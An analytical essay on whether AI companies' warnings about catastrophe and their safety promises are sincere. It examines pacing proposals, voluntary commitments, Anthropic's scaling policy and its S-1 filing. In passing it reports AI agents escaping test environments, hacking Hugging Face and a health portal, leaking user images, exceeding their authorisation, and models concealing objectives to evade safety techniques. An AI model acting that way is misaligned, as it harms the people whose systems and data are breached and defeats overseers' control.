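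Musk's conduct in March 2023 is the critics' best example. He signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, and in the same month he incorporated xAI, which would go on to build them. A pause would have held OpenAI back while his new company hired staff and bought chips, as we would expect him to want if he were trying to slow his rivals. Sincere fear could also lead someone to start an AI company if he trusted nobody else to build the technology, and Musk's fears were already years old. But his signature is very poor evidence that he was willing to stop.

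### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe. Cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and he argues that AI companies respond by talking about much greater harm in the future. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Then the open letter about losing control of civilisation appeared, followed in May by another about extinction, which Altman and Amodei signed. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the second letter and praised the voluntary rules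 that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

In March 2023, laws about AI's present dangers were close, and OpenAI had just released GPT-4. Companies had reason to warn of distant dangers then whether they wanted to distract lawmakers or were sincerely afraid of AI's progress, so the timing can't show which explanation is right. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. He suspects that the companies noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. If so, the warnings were useful to the companies, but they could still be true and sincere.

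He also observes that even the nuclear industry never tried this trick and always played down the risk of catastrophe. This could equally support the companies, because industries usually hide their dangers to avoid scaring off customers. An industry that advertises them is either using an unusual strategy or actually worried.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives a scholarly version of the charge. It borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow current and urgent problems, and argues that AGI hype reinforces calls for unregulated progress. But in 2026 the companies that warned the loudest were calling for regulation. Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress does not fit the charge either, since someone trying to distract lawmakers from present harms would have emphasized existential threats instead. According to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering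 by AI leaders*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Altman listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation, and did not mention the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015.

Exaggerated fears can still produce bad laws, whoever raises them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of software that claims to recognise emotions. Early drafts of the AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper calls a wishful worry, until campaigners drew attention to the harm the software was already doing. But researchers have done little to test the broader claim that fears of catastrophe distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that critics of the focus on extinction had made their case mostly in the popular media,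 and that hardly any scholarly work developed it systematically.

By 2026 the line between present and future harms had blurred. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, called the threat to humanity fictional and said that warnings about it could be a "marketing move" that drew attention away from automated scams. Two months earlier, though, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was a present harm, and it was the kind of behaviour that people who fear losing control of AI had predicted.

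### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

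Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did.

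Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under that kind of slowdown, the labs could still race each other in private.

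US Vice-President JD Vance found it strange that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that none of the companies had named a model it would delay, although they control their own release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training or testing over the summer, but in September they announced no further delay. Companies that wanted only good publicity could have made the same statements.

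Smaller developers objected that a freeze would protect the leading companies. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that whoever had the strongest model at the start of a freeze would dominate the market. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports his estimate that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a blanket slowdown under a private agreement would lock in the advantage of the few labs that already had the most compute and money.

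Whether they are right depends on which developers would have to slow down. If every developer froze, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If only the leaders slowed down, to half their speed, it would catch up in a year. Amodei proposed limits for frontier companies and wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan would probably help a developer that was close behind, at least until it reached the frontier and came under the same limits.

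His policy on China fits the capture charge better. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, out of China while American companies slow down. That would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But someone who feared both careless AI and Chinese dominance would want the same policy, because a slowdown that let China take the lead would defeat its purpose.

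Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money. On this theory, the companies would gain by competing less with each other, regardless of the effect on smaller firms. Anthropic did have a motive of this kind, because it was short of compute for its customers in the third quarter and slower training would have freed chips to serve them.

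The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Doing so would be the best evidence of sincerity, because the company would lose ground to its rivals. The companies answer that slowing down alone is so hard because of that competition. Companies would therefore be expected to call for a joint slowdown whether they were sincerely afraid or colluding, and readers can't tell which from the call alone.

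They differ over outside scrutiny. Companies colluding to save money would want a private agreement, whereas companies that feared each other's models would want someone to check that the others were keeping their word. Amodei made the evaluators his first step and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety legally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. This is the best evidence of sincerity in the episode, because outsiders with access to Anthropic's training may find something embarrassing. It is still only moderate evidence, because the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic can end it if it becomes too uncomfortable.

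The warnings also brought political trouble. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and Chinese state media attacked the plan as a response to Chinese competition. Anthropic already knew how much harm an unfriendly government could do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A company that tells officials its products are dangerous makes such orders easier to justify. But such trouble is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it, and while Amodei clearly foresaw the antitrust problem, he may not have foreseen Trump's reaction.

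The employees' letter of July 2026 shows how widely people in the industry share these concerns. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing it, and each of their signatures is much weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation.

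In his November essay, Amodei called for a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would first restrict the companies furthest ahead, so they would hurt Anthropic more than most. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

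Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Amodei makes AI sound too safe. Amodei writes that the risks can become very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it because Anthropic's strategy couldn't be justified otherwise. If commercial interest distorts anything in Amodei's essays, it is more likely to be this reassurance than the warnings. A company can survive if people believe that AI is dangerous, but it would struggle to defend building AI that nobody could make safe.

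### Whether the danger is real

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, accept that executives may exploit fear, but point out that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. They also say that they warned Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. They have a book to sell themselves, but their argument doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

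Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then decides that AI companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real. The warnings then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule her estimate should stay at 10%. To drop to 1% because of the warnings, she would need a reason to think that companies are more likely to warn of catastrophe when there is no danger. For a better estimate, she can look at how the models behave in tests and at what researchers with no shares in the companies think of the results.

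## Do AI companies do what they promised?

Companies that warn of danger often promise to do something about it. Outsiders can compare a promise with what the company later does, if they can find out.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws, to protect unreleased models from theft, to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to report what their models could and couldn't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

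The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws and whether it has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

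The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results section, because Palantir gets no points in the abstract and all three in the table of scores. The companies did best at marking AI-generated content, with 92%, but half of them had nothing to mark because they made no models that produce sound or images.

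The study's main limit is that it measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Suppose Northlight does everything it promised but publishes evidence for only ten of the 30 indicators. It would score 33%, while a rival that did half of what it promised and published all of it would score 50%. The companies had not promised to publish anything apart from their public reporting, and describing how they protect model weights might help thieves. But rewards for finding flaws work only if outsiders know about the rewards, so silence about them is stronger evidence of neglect than silence about model weights. Eight companies got no points for the commitment on rewards, and the average was 34%.

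A high score can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company acted against the same goal elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

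### OpenAI's promise of computing power

One of OpenAI's points was for advancing AI safety research. In mid-2023 it had promised 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and that its leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

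One of Fortune's sources said, as Quartz recounts, that OpenAI had never settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years. A team that got 1% to 2% received at most a tenth of what it was due if the promise meant 20% a year, and between a fifth and two-fifths if it meant 5%. OpenAI could have argued that it had three years left to make up the difference, but that argument became hard to defend once it disbanded the team.

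The broken promise is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of its beliefs. Leaders who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would have had little reason to give the team chips once it had brought them good publicity. But leaders who expected superintelligence soon, and wanted to build it first, would also have wanted those chips for their next model. Leike complained on leaving that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), which could happen under either kind of leader.

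The public learned of the shortfall because insiders talked to journalists. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports so that companies would control their own scores. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that a company could break a promise privately without lowering its score.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to be agreed case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

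By 2026 someone could argue that Anthropic had come close to meeting this trigger. Amodei's January forecast allowed for powerful AI within two years, and by the summer OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic. OpenAI kept competing. It could reply that Anthropic was ahead in coding tools but not in the race to AGI, that Anthropic was not careful enough, or that Amodei's forecast was wrong.

For the promise to take effect, OpenAI itself would have to conclude that a direct competitor was both safer and closer to success. Its behaviour would look the same whether it had abandoned the promise or was sincerely waiting for that condition to be met. According to Tech Brew, insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour. If they are right, OpenAI has abandoned the Charter without having to announce a breach.

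### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. A safety framework sets out the safeguards a company will apply at each level of model capability. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

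Anthropic kept the part of the promise that came due. In May 2025 it introduced the next set of safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests about weapons, and it later said it had managed this at a reasonable cost. In February 2026, before its models reached the higher levels, it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety. Third, a company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels on its own. The research organisation RAND had found that security against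 the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that if the company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

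The old promise also gave Anthropic a bad incentive, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. A company that has to pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, but they came to think that openly dropping a promise was better than leaving one in place that the company would not honour.

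Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had presented it. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should be held to account for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the promise was firm. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that its new commitments still had some force.

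Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had always allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version let it lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to cross a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government for regulation.

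Even so, the 2026 change was substantial. Suppose Northlight and its closest rival are both about to build a dangerous model, and neither has adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's second version, Northlight could go ahead only if the rival had crossed the threshold or was about to. Under the new version, Northlight would not have to wait even if it reached the threshold first, unless it had a clear lead or its rivals had strong safeguards.

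Dropping the promise is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect very capable models. If they had thought their models would never become dangerous, they could have kept the promise to pause for the good publicity and expected almost no disruption from it. Instead they dropped it and accepted headlines about broken promises. The evidence is limited, because ambiguous tests might have forced a pause even if the model was harmless. The change also shows that they were not willing to pause for long if other companies did not.

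### Promises that depend on rivals

The current promises concern "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

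| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead with a highly capable model | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has the lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards | It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

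The table leaves out a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic says it fears. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to pause in them.

Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's Charter would complement each other if both companies kept them. If OpenAI stopped competing when Anthropic came close to AGI, Anthropic would be more likely to have a significant lead, which would require it to delay until it could show that its model was safe. This would work only if Google and the other developers were also far behind, and if OpenAI trusted Anthropic enough to step aside.

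Anthropic revised the new framework four times between February and July. Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, it narrowed the definition of accelerated progress so that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is sensible, but the company is still changing the condition of its own promise as its models get closer to meeting it.

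### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training or testing in the summer of 2026, after their agents had broken out of test environments. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that OpenAI went further in late September, pausing training of its most capable models and holding back the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| What the company did | Was it voluntary? | What came before it | What it cost |
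|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training or testing in the summer | Yes | Their agents broke out of test environments | Research time |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | Yes | An agent escaped a secure environment and reached the internet | Research time while rivals kept working |
| OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped | Yes | The same escape | At least part of what it had spent on the model |
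| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards | Revenue from an earlier release |

No law required these decisions, but incidents made several of them hard to avoid. By September, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, broken into a government health data portal in Australia and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI would have had reason to stop even if its leaders worried only about lawsuits, regulators and customers.

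Suppose leaders who fear losing control of AI would pause after such an escape with probability 0.8, and leaders who care only about the company's legal and commercial interests would pause with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so someone who was 50% confident that OpenAI's leaders have this fear should become 62% confident. If OpenAI had paused in the spring, before it knew of any escape, the probabilities might have been 0.2 and 0.02, and the same person would have gone from 50% to 91% confident.

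The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra also has a commercial explanation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done. Those are safety problems, but a business would also hesitate to buy an agent that exceeded its permissions. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2, so the decision lost the company some months of sales at most.

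OpenAI's decision not to resume training the escaped model may have been a bigger sacrifice than a pause, because a pause only delays the benefit of the work already done. How much bigger depends on how far the training had got and whether OpenAI could reuse any of it.

Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. OpenAI's pauses are therefore somewhat better evidence of concern than they would be if the whole industry had stopped. But OpenAI also released a new model on 22 September, so it was still earning money from new products while it held others back.

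Calling for a slowdown was costly too, but mostly for other people, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time. The Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September, as traders worried that companies would spend less on chips. Shares recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less.

Mowshowitz wrote in April that he was more hopeful that a lab would take a particular stand now than that it would keep a promise to take one later. OpenAI's September pause gives some support to this view. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

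### What makes a promise informative

A promise is good evidence of sincerity if a company that didn't mean to keep it would be unlikely to make it. Suppose Northlight would gain $100 million in goodwill from an insincere safety promise but lose $500 million if outsiders could show that it had broken the promise. It will make the promise if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%.

Four defects reduce that chance. If the condition is vague, Northlight can deny that it has been met. If there is no deadline, Northlight can say it needs more time. If nobody outside the company checks, nobody may notice the breach. If the promise applies only when rivals behave well, Northlight can use one careless rival as an excuse.

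Suppose that exposure is certain if the promise has none of these defects, and that each defect halves the chance. An insincere promise with two defects would then cost Northlight an expected $125 million, more than it would gain. With three defects, the expected cost would fall to $62.5 million, less than the gain, so the promise would be worth making. A promise with two defects is therefore much stronger evidence of sincerity than one with three. The halving is only an illustration, since a missing checker may matter more than a missing deadline.

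Here is how the companies' promises compare.

| Promise | Measurable condition? | Deadline? | Outside checker? | Independent of rivals? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Mostly not | No | No | Yes | Average score of 53% for public evidence |
| OpenAI's compute for superalignment (2023) | Partly | Four years | No | Yes | OpenAI disbanded the team within a year |
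| OpenAI's promise to stop competing (2018) | Partly | No | No | No | OpenAI still competes |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Partly | Before models reached the next level | Limited | Mostly | Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |
| Anthropic's regular risk reports (2026) | Yes | Every three to six months | In some cases | Yes | First report in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (September 2026) | Partly | No | The evaluators themselves | Yes | Work had begun by November |

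AI companies have been best at keeping their promises to publish reports and give evaluators access. These promises are also much easier to keep than a promise to pause, which may explain their record as much as their wording does. OpenAI's superalignment promise specified a share of its chips and did not depend on what rivals did, but OpenAI still broke it. Breaking it might have been harder if someone outside the company had been measuring the team's share.

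Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make precise commitments that fit their business and that the public can verify. They suggest, for example, that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment. They also praise Anthropic for keeping a public page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

Anthropic's current framework includes some outside checks. Each year a third party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures, though not whether its models are safe. Outside experts must also review its risk reports in certain circumstances, and can publish their disagreements. Williams and Freund nevertheless complained in March that Anthropic still largely set its own goals and judged its own progress. Employees can also check on a company, as they did at OpenAI. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop its employees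 from raising safety concerns in public.

A sincere company may have good reasons to avoid strict promises. Mowshowitz summarizes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, as arguing that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. A promise that looked sensible in 2023 might require the wrong safeguard in 2026. So the lack of a strict promise is only weak evidence that a company is insincere. But a company that wants this flexibility can't expect outsiders to treat its intentions as binding.

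Spending on safety would be easier to promise and check than a pause. Anthropic said in September that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research computing power during a sample week in July. That week may not be typical, and the figure depends on what counts as safety work. It also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all its computing power. If two-thirds of Anthropic's computing power went to research, 6% of that would be 4% of the total. Anthropic had not promised a particular share, so the figure doesn't show whether it kept a promise, but it gives outsiders a baseline if the company reports it again.

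On the day Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei made a much broader promise. Hindustan Times quotes him saying the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as it needed to be confident they were safe and would remain under human control. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

Taken literally, this promise is close to the one Anthropic dropped in February, and it has no exception for careless rivals. But the July framework says that Anthropic cannot commit on its own to its full safety recommendations, and its S-1 describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. Amodei also didn't say how confidence would be measured, set a deadline or name an outside judge. Anthropic could therefore release its next model on schedule, say it was confident, and claim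 to have kept its word. The promise would be easier to test if the company published the evidence it would require before a release and let its new evaluators say whether the model had met that standard.

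## What do the companies tell investors when false statements carry liability?

Amodei made his broad promise about pacing on the day Anthropic listed its shares. Investors who bought those shares could also rely on Anthropic's registration statement (S-1), where a false claim can cost the company billions of dollars. OpenAI has kept its S-1 confidential, so Anthropic's is the better source on how a frontier company describes itself when investors can sue over mistakes.

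### Liability for a registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if they bought shares issued under a registration statement that, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or was misleading because it left one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors usually don't have to show that they read the statement or that anyone meant to deceive them.

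The company itself has almost no defence. It can argue that the investor already knew the truth, or that the shares fell for some other reason. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also escape liability by proving that they investigated carefully, so they have a strong reason to question the company's claims before the sale.

Anthropic offered 825 million shares in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If a false statement in the filing inflated the price by $10 a share, buyers could claim up to $8.25 billion. The same mistake carries much less legal risk in an interview, because an investor who sues over it usually has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about the truth.

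Section 11 imposes liability for honest mistakes as well as lies, so a company may leave out claims that its leaders believe but can't substantiate. If an S-1 omits a claim, that is therefore only weak evidence that the leaders doubt it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't vouch for the claims that remain, either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy.

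Companies can also leave gaps in early versions for innocent reasons. When Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, it left its third-quarter revenue blank, and some people accused it of hiding bad results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) rejects this because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, which was too little time to finish the accounts to the required standard. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that a company trying to delay bad news could have reported figures only up to June. Those figures would have become too old to use on 13 November anyway. Anthropic supplied the missing results on 2 November, along with a table of contractual obligations that it had left blank in seven earlier versions.

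### Forecasts, opinions and puffery

Most disputed claims about AI concern the future. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts by companies that file regular public reports. If such a company identifies a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, investors generally can't win damages when the forecast turns out wrong. Several appeals courts have applied this protection even to forecasts that the speaker allegedly knew to be false.

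Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour for forecasts. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no public reports against which investors can check its forecasts, and an unusually strong incentive to excite them. It can still rely on an older, judge-made rule that specific warnings may prevent a forecast from being misleading, but this protection is less certain, which is one reason American companies rarely print revenue forecasts in their prospectuses. CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026) records that Anthropic's projection of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028 reached the public through Reuters' unnamed sources. Now that Anthropic is listed, its new forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour, so they deserve slightly less trust than those in its S-1.

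The US Supreme Court set out a separate rule for opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. Investors sued after the federal government accused the company of taking kickbacks. The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that an opinion can break the law in other ways.

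Suppose Northlight writes in its S-1: "We believe that AI will do most of our research by 2028." It doesn't happen, and the shares fall.

| What investors discover | Could Northlight be liable? |
|---|---|
| Its leaders believed the statement and had reasonable grounds | No |
| Its leaders did not believe it | Yes |
| It added "because AI already does half of it", when the true figure was a tenth | Yes, because the reason it gave was a false fact |
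| Its leaders believed it, but had left out that their own forecasting team expected 2035 | Quite possibly, because investors would assume that the team's work supported the claim |
| One junior researcher had disagreed | Probably not |

Given the second row, an opinion in an S-1 is better evidence of belief than the same opinion in an interview. How much better depends on whether anyone could prove that the company didn't believe it. At an AI company there is a fair chance of that, since staff write down a great deal and lawsuits can expose their messages. The last row applies to companies whose staff disagree with one another. Northlight doesn't have to report every dissenter, so investors can learn little from an S-1 about how widely employees share the official view.

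Other statements, even in an S-1, are too vague to support a lawsuit, so they are weak evidence of what a company believes. Courts call them puffery and reason that no sensible investor would rely on them. In 2009 a federal appeals court put JPMorgan Chase's claims about its integrity and disciplined risk management in this category. Anthropic's stated goal of helping to "bring forth an age of miracles", quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026), surely belongs there too.

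### Punished claims about AI

The SEC can punish false claims about AI without waiting for investors to sue. In March 2024 it settled cases against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for what its chairman called "AI washing". Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. The company admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never used the data this way, but kept making such claims until 2023. Global Predictions had falsely described itself as the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

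The SEC brought these cases under the rules for investment advisers, not section 11, and both concerned what the companies' systems already did. An examiner could ask to see Delphia's algorithm and find that it didn't exist. If Anthropic misstated how much of its code Claude writes, an examiner could find out in a similar way, but nobody can check a forecast of AGI or the company's hopes for the 2030s like that.

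### Why companies warn too much

Warnings to investors have the opposite bias. SEC rules require a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares, and investors can't easily sue over a risk it has described. Suppose leaving out a paragraph about some remote danger creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit. The expected cost of leaving it out is $2 million, while writing it takes a lawyer a few hours. The lawyer will include it whether the company's leaders think the danger is likely or absurd, so the warning's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

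A warning is more informative when it describes something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for presenting security failures as a possibility after the company had found one in its social network, Google+. Lawyers watch this wording closely because a company can mislead people by writing that something "may" happen when it knows it already has.

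### Anthropic's warnings

By Nolan's count, Anthropic gave about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page filing, or 31%, to risk. The New Republic says the filing is 400 pages long, which would make the share 24%. Either figure mostly reflects how many ways a company of this size can lose money.

Even the phrase "existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. After that, his company could hardly sell shares without mentioning the danger, whatever his colleagues thought of it. Anthropic did add that people "within our organization" share this concern, but its staff had already made that plain in years of public statements.

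The more specific warnings are better evidence. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It said this might make it harder to measure how well the models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. The models' improvement has already happened, and disclosing it is awkward for a company whose reputation rests on safety. Anthropic also disclosed that its models increasingly perform its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The warning that Claude's effects on mental health are "not yet fully understood" is weaker evidence, because any chatbot company could include it in a filing.

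One of the risks stems from Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal is good evidence that the company will give up some revenue for its principles, but it isn't evidence that its leaders expect AGI, since someone who expected only modest progress could object to surveillance just as strongly.

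### The business plan

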